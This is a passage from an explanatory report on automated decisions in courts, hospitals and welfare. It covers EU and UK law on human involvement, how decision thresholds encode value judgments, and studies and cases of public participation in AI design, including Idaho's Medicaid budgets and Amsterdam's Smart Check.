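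Automated decisions that use health data also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European clinic that let software send patients home after an eye scan would probably need one of these. A public body may not be able to rely on consent, because according to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power. Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions.

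Article 22 appears to cover only full automation, but in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) the EU's Court of Justice extended it in December 2023 to some scores that others use to make decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by having one firm produce the score and another refuse the loan.

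The ruling addresses a concern similar to Vos's about 1,000 recommendations, because it depends on how much the score influences the decision and not just on who signs it. But "strongly" is vague. The ruling probably covers a bank that follows the score 99% of the time, but it may not cover a doctor who follows an alert 60% of the time.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula isn't enough for this, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a longer record at the same address. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or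 court must see the material and weigh the interests on both sides. Like Article 22, this right covers decision support only where a score has the kind of influence described in *SCHUFA*.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Its version lists when organisations may automate a decision, and would let them use the contract exception even if a person could have decided instead. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments described below. Vos was still quoting the original wording in August 2026.

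The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, which Vos also suggests in a footnote creates uncertainty there. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and removed the general ban. An organisation may now automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets her make her case, and gives her a way to get human intervention and contest the result. It normally still needs explicit consent, or a legal basis in the substantial public interest, to automate a decision that uses health data or other sensitive data.

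The Act doesn't cover decision support unless the human decision-maker's involvement is too slight to be meaningful. Whether it is meaningful depends partly on how far the decision was reached through profiling, as under the parallel rules for law enforcement. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it. The Act lets companies and agencies automate many decisions, but it doesn't give software the status of a court, so it doesn't answer Vos's question about Article 6.

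*State v. Loomis* is about decision support. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores at sentencing, and Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret and that the scores described groups rather than him. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the "determinative factor" in whether he can safely live under supervision in the community. Reports that contain a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, and that studies have questioned whether the tool treats minorities fairly.

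Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge to take part in the decision. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts and is hard to enforce even there, because a judge swayed by a score can usually find another reason for the same sentence.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, so it applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. The uses it classes as high-risk include helping judges to research and apply the law, assessing who qualifies for public benefits and health services, and setting prices for health insurance. Under Article 14, developers must design each such system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties may not apply to a system that performs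 only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, as a bail score does.

Developers and users of these systems have more time to prepare than the Act first gave them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses such as courts and benefits were due to start. It delayed those duties to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review, and set a start date of August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In the original Act, those products included medical devices that need outside approval, and therefore most software that reads scans.

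Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't give a patient or defendant a right to a human decision. As Vos notes, it also doesn't stop judges from using machine recommendations. The Act's preamble says that the final decision in court must remain a "human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation. The binding rules require that someone be able to override the software, and a judge could meet that requirement even if she accepted all 1,000 recommendations she received.

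## Which choices belong to the people affected?

A right to a human decision does not affect most of a tool's design. Before a judge sees a defendant's score, someone has chosen what the score predicts, which records go into it, and how high it must be before the tool recommends jail. Each choice involves both an empirical question and a value judgment. The table separates the two for the invented court tool.

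| Choice | What data can show | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the tool | How many missed hearings it would prevent, and at what cost | Whether the county should sort defendants by risk at all |
| What to predict | How closely a recorded event tracks the goal | Whether the goal is fewer missed hearings or fewer people who flee |
| Which data to use | How much accuracy each fact adds | Whether it is fair to use a fact such as a postcode |
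| How to weigh the two kinds of error | How many false alarms each extra catch costs | How many are worth it |
| How to share errors between groups | Each group's error rates under each design | Which inequality matters most |
| What appeal to offer | How often appeals correct mistakes, and how long they take | How much delay and expense a correction is worth |

Defendants have no special ability to answer the questions in the middle column. They have the strongest claim to be heard on those in the right-hand column, because they live with the results. The two kinds of question are easy to confuse, since a value judgment can look like a technical shortcut. For example, predicting healthcare costs instead of health needs determined which patients got extra help, though it seemed like a convenient choice.

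When choosing data for their custody tool, Durham's developers could test whether postcodes made it more accurate, but no test could settle whether a man should get a worse rating because of where he lives. Health records raise a similar question when an institution wants to use them for a new purpose. During the pandemic, the UK government collected and shared more health data under emergency laws, with very little public consultation. *The power and promise of transparency*, by Laverty, Jones and colleagues, reports on three citizens' juries that discussed these measures in spring 2021, after the sharing had begun.

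### What a threshold implies about harm

The choice about errors has an exact form. Let *p* be the probability that a patient will get worse, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a miss. If the tool calls the emergency team, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Calling the team is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means

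*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, the figure the invented hospital used. If a court thinks a needless detention is ten times as bad as a wrong release, its threshold for jail is 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. At a score of 0.50, the hospital would send a doctor to the patient and the court would release the defendant, even if both models were equally accurate.

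Any threshold *t* also implies that a miss is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the people who chose it thought about harm. At the invented county's threshold of 0.25, a missed hearing counts as three times as bad as a needless action. That threshold is far too high for a text message, which costs almost nothing and annoys few people. For jail, the same threshold implies that one missed hearing is worse than locking up two people who would have come to court. A county that uses the same score for reminders, supervision and jail needs a separate threshold for each.

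The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that acting prevents all the harm of a miss. If the emergency team can prevent only half of that harm, *M* falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.18. Researchers can measure how much harm the team prevents, so this part of the calculation is an empirical question.

The hospital can also use accuracy data to estimate how many false alarms a lower threshold would add. Suppose 100 patients score between 0.10 and 0.20, and 14 of them get worse. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 catches those 14 and adds 86 false alarms, or about six for each patient caught. Someone who would accept nine false alarms to catch one patient should lower the threshold, while someone who would accept only five should keep it at 0.20. These two people could agree on every figure, so the data can't settle their disagreement. The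 Dane County data had the same limit, because they couldn't show how bad needless cash bail is compared with a missed hearing.

Two harms can be hard to compare even when both are medical, as with PECARN, a widely used rule that helps doctors decide which children with head injuries need a CT scan. According to Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, its designers wanted it to miss very few brain injuries, so doctors who follow it scan many healthy children. The radiation can cause fatal cancers. Researchers can estimate how many missed injuries and cancers to expect at each threshold for ordering a scan. But a missed injury harms a child right away, while a cancer may appear decades later in a different child who was never in danger from a head injury. In bail decisions, the two harms also fall on different people, since detention harms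 the defendant and release may harm someone else.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, considered a different trade-off. Each had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to reflect the range of public attitudes to automated decisions. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury, helped run the juries. The jurors first learned about AI and data protection law, then heard two experts argue for opposite priorities.

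*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how jurors voted in four settings when they had to choose among three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain each decision fully. System B was as accurate as the expert and could identify which facts mattered, but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

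| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing whom to interview for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest that they valued explanations people could act on. A stroke patient needs fast treatment, and jurors heard that most patients never ask how doctors made the diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to improve her next application. Jurors also doubted that a job had one best candidate, so they saw less to gain from accuracy in hiring.

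The criminal justice case provoked the most heated debate. According to HERC, a health-data research centre in Manchester, the software would decide who was offered a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure. Durham's police did something similar with Checkpoint. Some jurors thought an explanation would give offenders something definite to work on and help officers discuss it with them. Others distrusted the data, or doubted that software could judge a person's potential to reoffend. But eight chose the most accurate system, and some argued that it could reduce the risk to the public or remove individual officers' biases.

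Support for explanations depended on whether the question mentioned giving up accuracy. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three were willing to give up accuracy for one. In an earlier survey cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that provided explanations, but nobody asked them what they would give up for it.

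The gap between health and criminal justice may partly reflect who spoke to the jurors. A kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical cases. The witnesses for the other two cases were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the software rather than be judged by it. No defendant told the jurors how a wrong decision would affect them. The jurors represented the general public, so their choices for defendants could differ from what defendants would choose for themselves.

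The organisers also invented the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. In practice, a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, as the two-fact formula was when compared with COMPAS. A court can then have the explanation without giving up any accuracy, so a jury doesn't need to choose between them.

### Turning answers into weights for kidneys

A survey can also produce numbers that software uses directly. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. Software finds the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets may tie, however, and committees often set the priorities behind such choices with little explanation. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked the public instead.

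The researchers first asked 100 online participants which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count. Participants named age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that shouldn't, but the researchers had used age as their example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers turned these into three contrasts, which gave eight imaginary patients: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 participants saw every possible pair of patients and chose which of the two should get a single kidney.

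A standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts such choices into scores. If two patients have scores *a* and *b*, the model predicts that a participant will choose the first with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people will choose the first patient over the second.

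In simulations of five years of exchanges, using these survey-based scores to break ties left the total share of patients who found a match at about 62%, but the most favoured type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

A score of 1 against 0.236 means that most people, when forced to choose, pick the first patient, not that they think her life is worth four times as much. Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order and got nearly the same matches, so only the ranking mattered for breaking ties. A ranking isn't enough to set a threshold, which depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If 90% of a panel say that needless jail is worse than a missed hearing, the county still doesn't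 know whether it is twice as bad or twenty times as bad. To find out, the county would have to ask a question such as how many missed hearings the panel would accept to spare one person a needless week in jail.

### When the same person gives two answers

Such surveys usually ask each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on pairs that divided opinion they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Only five of the 52 people included in the analysis of the larger of the two studies were perfectly consistent.

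People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain these changes. The changes were most common when a person's other answers suggested that she saw the two patients as nearly equal. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates of change, 6–20% on average, among 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. Some participants also seemed to change how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts as the sessions went on. Models trained on the answers of people whose answers were least stable predicted those people's choices less accurately, and became less accurate over time.

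Keswani and colleagues ask which answer should count when someone changes her mind. Her later answer has a better claim if she changed it because she had thought more about people on the waiting list, but not if she was tired. A record of her choices can't show why she changed her mind, but a conversation might, which is an advantage of juries over surveys.

Random changes in people's answers should mostly cancel out in a large group, but they matter more if a designer builds a separate model of each person. Suppose 60% of people really favour one patient, 40% favour the other, and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. A survey would still show a majority for the first patient, but a smaller one of about 57%. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not test whether pooled results are stable.

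### WeBuildAI's models of individuals

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) built such models in *WeBuildAI*, a project with a non-profit organisation whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to local charities. Someone has to decide which charity gets each delivery, and a nearby charity may need the food less than one across town. The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, charities and the organisation's staff.

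Each participant could train a model by choosing between two possible recipients at a time, or write her own scoring rule. She then looked at how the resulting models behaved and picked the one that represented her best. When a new donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the charities, and the software combined the rankings using the Borda count, a voting rule. Participants also helped decide how much weight each group's votes should carry.

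With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a school pantry second and a church last, while two rank the pantry first, the church second and the shelter last. The pantry wins with 7 points, against 6 for the shelter and 2 for the church. That may be a good compromise, but a simple majority vote would have sent the food to the shelter. The choice of voting rule is therefore another value judgment, and a designer can easily make it without asking anyone.

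This method gives people influence over every delivery without a meeting about each one. It suits a tool that ranks recipients by a few understandable facts. It would be harder to use for the ward tool, because a patient can't say how much a change in her blood tests should raise the estimate of her risk. She could still help choose what happens once the estimate is high.

### German views of AI in legal disputes

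Surveys can also ask people to explain their answers. In June 2025, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 488 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask a chatbot for legal advice, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool handles the dispute without a human judge. The participants described the risks and benefits of both uses of AI in their own words, rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained the rating.

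On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave chatbots an average rating of 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for resolving disputes, both slightly favourable. The ratings were almost the same even though the AI Act regulates dispute resolution more strictly. Errors were the most common worry about both uses. The absence of a human was the second most common worry about dispute resolution, but the third about advice, after doubts about the chatbot's knowledge. Respondents expected advice tools mainly to help with procedures and documents, and dispute tools mainly to save time.

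Respondents disagreed about how much human involvement a case needs. Some wanted a judge who could respond to feelings and circumstances, while others would accept software if a lawyer checked it. They also disagreed about neutrality. Some expected software to be harder to corrupt than a judge, but one had noticed that chatbots often change their answer when a user says they are wrong. Many thought cheap advice would help people who can't afford a lawyer, though others expected people who are good with technology to benefit most. Some would accept AI in simple rent disputes, to reduce the courts' workload, but not in complicated cases. Respondents also differed over how far to trust the output, and several feared that others would trust it too much.

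These ratings reflect factual beliefs as well as values. People who believed that AI makes fair and unbiased recommendations were more likely to accept it in both roles, whereas their trust in Germany's existing legal system made no significant difference. Researchers can test whether a particular tool is biased, so a respondent who learned the results might change her rating without changing her values. The question about disputes was also ambiguous, because the study's term "mediation" could cover either a suggested settlement or a binding decision, and someone might welcome only the suggestion. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that a broad consensus is unlikely for now, and that AI services should be offered alongside existing ones rather than replace them.

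### What lawyers and clinicians notice

Professionals can see problems that neither a jury nor a survey would reveal. Feng and colleagues describe a team of a children's emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists who worked with an AI agent to predict which children with head injuries had a brain injury. The agent's first model had an AUC of 0.92, but it relied partly on whether the notes mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn about a bleed from a CT scan, and the tool was supposed to help them decide whether to order one. The team found that many of the children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed, and removed those children from the data.

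A later version of the tool worked much better at one of the two hospitals, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.71 at the other. About three quarters of the patients in the data came from the first hospital. The team set the software to give the two hospitals equal weight, which raised the lower AUC to 0.80 and left the higher one unchanged. If the change had made the tool worse at the first hospital, the team, which included no parents, would have been deciding how much worse it could get for the children there in order to improve it for those at the second.

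Lawyers notice who will bear the consequences of a mistake. Two US lawyers helped design the study in *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and eight others analysed invented cases about medical AI. In the main example, a hospital's software translates doctors' messages for patients but fails to remove private details before sending the text to an outside language model.

The lawyers expected patients to sue the doctor, because they had met her. They thought the patients would probably lose, because they would struggle to prove an injury that the law recognises. The doctor would have had little control over the tool. The hospital had the most power to prevent the harm, since it chose the software and could write conditions into the contract, but its main incentives were to protect its doctors and avoid wasting money on a tool they wouldn't use. The lawyers mainly advised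 patients to refuse the translation tool.

The study recommends that the hospital ask for accuracy figures that count a translation mistake more heavily if it could do more damage to a patient's health, so that a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy greeting. The lawyers could see that the hospital needed such weights, but they couldn't set them from their legal training. A doctor could rank the medical dangers, and a patient might know that her teenage son reads her messages aloud to her, so a badly translated diagnosis would reach him first. The study interviewed only lawyers, so it could not collect that kind of knowledge.

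### The case for experts, courts and legislatures

Some of these choices should probably stay with institutions, though expertise supports a claim to decide only the parts of a question it covers. Twelve former patients would probably not spot the brain bleeds in the training data, and a vote could not make that model valid. Freedman and colleagues would want medical experts to tell participants what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects, but they doubt that medical training helps much in judging whether it should matter that a patient has small children.

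Courts have a role because a majority can be unfair. Most participants in Freedman and colleagues' study thought race shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, but a patient's protection from discrimination shouldn't depend on who answered the survey. If a panel chose a lower threshold for jailing people from an unpopular neighbourhood, a judge should be able to strike that threshold down even if the panel had deliberated carefully.

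The strongest argument for letting a legislature decide is that a tool's errors also affect people who aren't on any panel. Former defendants know what a week in jail does to a job and a family, but they have an interest in a high threshold for detention, and a victim of someone released by mistake may want a low one. Taxpayers pay for both the jail and the missed hearings. Voters can remove legislators who balance these interests badly, which they can't do with a panel that has already disbanded.

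A legislature can also make the rule the same everywhere. If one county's panel decides that needless detention is three times as bad as a wrong release, its threshold is 0.75. If the next county's panel decides it is ten times as bad, its threshold is 0.91. A defendant with a score of 0.80 would be jailed in the first county and released in the second. Participation is also expensive. The 36 members of the two English juries each received £525, or £18,900 in total, not counting the cost of staff and witnesses. A hospital with dozens of tools can't hold a jury for each one.

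Legislators seldom make the choice when it is left to them. New York's law required judges to consider the risk of flight but set no limit on how many people they could needlessly jail to prevent one missed hearing. When the law doesn't set that limit, a vendor or a committee does. Kieslich and colleagues point out that EU law leaves risk assessment mainly to companies and doesn't require them to consult the public. A legislature could instead set a minimum threshold for detention and let each county decide with its defendants when to send a hearing reminder.

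## Does participation change the tools?

An institution can invite affected people to discuss a tool and then ignore what they say. To find out how often participants have real influence, researchers have mostly studied the documents that projects publish about themselves.

### How much influence participants get

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues read 80 research papers describing AI projects designed with some form of participation, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. In all 80 projects, participants could help shape the user interface, such as how the software explained its output. They could influence the system's purpose in only eight projects. The number was also eight for projects where they could affect the model, for instance by suggesting which facts it should use or where to put the threshold. No project let participants decide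 against using AI.

The project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved from start to finish. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one researcher told Delgado and colleagues. The interviewees blamed short deadlines, uncertain funding and managers' targets. Some saved time by using stand-ins for participants, including models that voted in their place, as in WeBuildAI.

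Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects gives a more favourable picture. It records participation in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57. Far fewer projects had participation in training the model (16) or developing it (9). A project can count at several stages.

In both surveys, participants rarely influenced the model itself. They influenced its purpose in a tenth of the papers Delgado and colleagues surveyed, but in about two thirds of the projects Mushkani surveyed. The difference is probably because Mushkani used a stricter definition of participation and included many community-led projects, while Delgado and colleagues accepted any paper that described using participatory methods to design AI.

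Neither survey can show whether participation made the tools better. Suppose a panel asks a court to remove postcodes from its risk score, and the developers agree. This would count as influence in a survey, but the developers may have planned to remove them anyway. The scores may also hardly change, because other facts about a defendant give much the same information as the postcode. To find out what the panel achieved, someone would have to compare the tool with the one the court would otherwise have used.

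Public records also contain little about what happened later. Only 29 of the atlas's 131 projects have an end date, and Mushkani warns that projects with communications staff or a duty to publish are easier to find. Two better-documented cases, one from Idaho and one from Amsterdam, show more of what participants changed. Both concern public benefits rather than hospitals or courts, though courts decided much of the Idaho case.

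### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for services that help adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. The state used a formula to turn an assessment of each person's needs into a budget. After the state cut many budgets, recipients asked how the formula worked, and officials replied that it was a trade secret. According to the Associated Press (2016), the officials later offered to show 12 residents the budget information if they promised to keep it secret. The residents refused and continued with a lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which had begun in January 2012.

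The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* puts the cuts at up to 40%, while Courthouse News reports that some people lost more than half their budget. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill stopped the cuts, restoring about $30 million a year in assistance, and an appeal court upheld his order in 2015. The state also had to make its formula public.

The court found fault with both the state's explanations and its formula. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016), the state twice proposed a notice that did not explain why people's budgets had changed. In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.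 Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lead lawyer for the recipients, has said that the state threw out about two thirds of its past records because of errors and built the formula from the rest.

The settlement, which the court approved in January 2017, covered about 4,000 people. The state agreed to develop a replacement tool with an outside consultant and "input from class members, among others", according to an order quoted by Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho says that it, recipients and their families have "input and oversight". The state also had to explain budget changes better, offer free training on appeals and let recipients choose someone to help them appeal.

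The two sides even argued over the wording of a notice about the settlement, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. People need to understand the letter inviting them to help design a tool before they can take part. The recipients' lawyers wanted the notice to be readable at a fifth-grade level, about age ten. The state proposed a more precise sentence about the deadlines, which would have required an eleventh-grade reading level.

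The settlement aimed for a new tool within two years. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, the state missed an agreed date of 2020 and a final court deadline of 2022, and still had no new system in 2024. The court has since appointed a special master, an official who reports to the judge, to help the two sides finish the work and find an assessment that recipients can understand.

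In the meantime, secrecy became a problem again because the state had adopted an assessment whose user's manual belonged to an outside organisation. In 2023 another judge ruled that recipients who appealed a budget cut could ask for the manual, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). She suggested that the state could instead provide independent assessors with access to it.

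Until the new tool is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The delay has therefore harmed recipients less than it might have. The lawsuit changed a great deal, but most of the benefits came from court orders rather than from recipients' part in the design. By 2024 the design process had not produced a tool to compare with the old one.

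### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients before it tried its Smart Check model on real applicants. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who find nothing wrong in more than half of the cases they examine. The city wanted the model to make that selection instead. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of applications with errors, and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

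In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It also objected to the use of personal data, the lack of transparency about the city's algorithms, and the lack of democratic control over them.

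The council considered the tool disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would have to profile 1,600 applicants to look for about 48 frauds. Officials could reply that Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes, which can leave people owing money to the city.

The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project. Its tests then showed how hard it was to treat different groups equally:

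| Who or what selected applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, 2022 | Applicants of other nationalities, and men |
| Adjusted model in testing | Neither Dutch nor other nationals |
| Adjusted model in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Developers adjusted the model by giving past cases more or less weight in training depending on the applicant's nationality. In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while a person also reviewed each one. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city reported that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the check for bias was inconclusive.

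Neither account gives enough figures to settle the disagreement about accuracy. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists did have unusual access, since city officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. Both accounts report that the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the elected city council backed him the following April.

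The Participation Council changed the list of variables but not the decision to run a pilot. Nobody has reported how the model would have performed with age included, so it is unclear whether the change made the model fairer. If the city had taken the council's main advice in March 2022, it could have saved part of the roughly €535,000 it spent on the project. But the city measured its caseworkers' bias while developing the model, and it might not have done so otherwise. It now relies on those caseworkers again, and it abolished the Participation Council in 2024.

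### Participation without power

Critics use the term "participation washing" for inviting people to take part without letting them make any of the decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against it in 2022. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), Sloane's group distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a model do work that improves it, but may have no say in its use. People who answer a survey are consulted. Participation as justice would also give participants lasting power over the project.

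Abeba Birhane and colleagues, also in 2022, sorted projects by what the organisers wanted from participants. Some organisers want a more accurate model, others want a better design process, and others want to explore with a community what it needs. A hospital could make a ward tool more accurate by asking patients to correct their records, without asking whether they wanted the tool.

Amsterdam's council had more influence than this critique might suggest, since the city removed variables on its advice. But the city could also cite the consultation as a sign of responsible design, even though the people it consulted had told it to stop. Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended brief consultation as better than nothing. That is true if it improves the tool, but it can be worse than nothing if it helps an agency defend a tool that participants rejected.

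### Himmelreich's objection

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks more participation is often the wrong remedy. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he argues that broad participation takes a lot of time and money, which can create new injustices because people have unequal amounts of both. A defendant with two jobs is less likely to attend a three-day meeting than a retired lawyer. He also considers much participation redundant, since legislatures, regulators and courts already govern technology on the public's behalf. He would rather make those institutions more democratic, especially the agencies that carry out the law.

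The Idaho case partly supports him. Recipients won through an existing institution, the courts, while the special arrangements for participation achieved much less. But the court acted only because recipients sued, with a civil liberties group representing them.

In Amsterdam, participation brought scrutiny earlier than the elected council could. The Participation Council heard about Smart Check more than a year before elected councillors learned of the pilot, and had already objected to it. The councillors learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, and did not get a vote on it beforehand. In Utah, even the doctors on the state's licensing board learned of the prescription chatbot only after it was in use. Existing institutions can oversee a tool only if someone tells them about it in time. Still, Groot Wassink and the elected council had the authority to end the Amsterdam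 project, which the Participation Council lacked.

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that decisions affecting the public should include the people affected, and that this entitles them to help set a system's aims and acceptable risks and to contest its results. They accept that courts and hospitals may have to limit participation because of technical oversight or legal accountability. Their argument is stronger for a court's risk score than for a tool a private firm uses to sort its own emails, because the state can use the score to jail someone.

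Organisers can reduce the problem of unequal free time by paying participants, choosing them by lot or meeting in the evening. Participation still costs money, though volunteers can sometimes do a great deal. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which contributors, some without formal training, helped build translation systems for over 30 African languages. They also cite research on a "participatory ceiling" for the large general-purpose models that many new tools are built on. A hospital's patients could influence how its chatbot handles their messages, but not how a distant company trained the underlying model.

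### Who gets asked, and who gets left out

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 AI projects found participants. Most recruited either the people who would use the system to make decisions or the people who labelled and supplied its data. Patients bear the consequences when a tool for healthcare workers makes mistakes, but one project building such a tool left them out, partly because they were harder to involve and had a less direct relationship with it.

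The researchers also interviewed five people who had run such projects. They concluded that the results depended heavily on relationships with community groups, which take time to build, and that few projects recorded their recruitment in enough detail for others to repeat it. They did not interview the community groups, which might have described those relationships differently.

Asking the general public is a poor substitute for asking affected people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when researchers rewarded accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal made recipients only slightly more trusting.

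Some people affect or are affected by a tool without dealing with it directly. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers in this position. They propose that such people need three things, in this order: enough information to understand their part in a system, a real chance to consent or refuse, and some power over the outcome. A patient whose old records helped train another hospital's ward tool may not have even the first of these. The study didn't interview patients or defendants, so it offers a way to think about their position but no evidence of what they want.

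### What the law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. It has been delayed and should apply from December 2, 2027. It doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a hospital that buys a tool to read scans wouldn't normally need this assessment.

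The organisation must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, and how people will oversee it. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how to handle complaints, and report the results to a regulator. But Article 27 doesn't require it to consult affected people. The Act's preamble says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of those people, independent experts and civil society groups.

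The GDPR goes slightly further. An organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The organisation decides what is appropriate, but European regulators' guidelines say it should record its reasons if it doesn't ask them or goes against their views.

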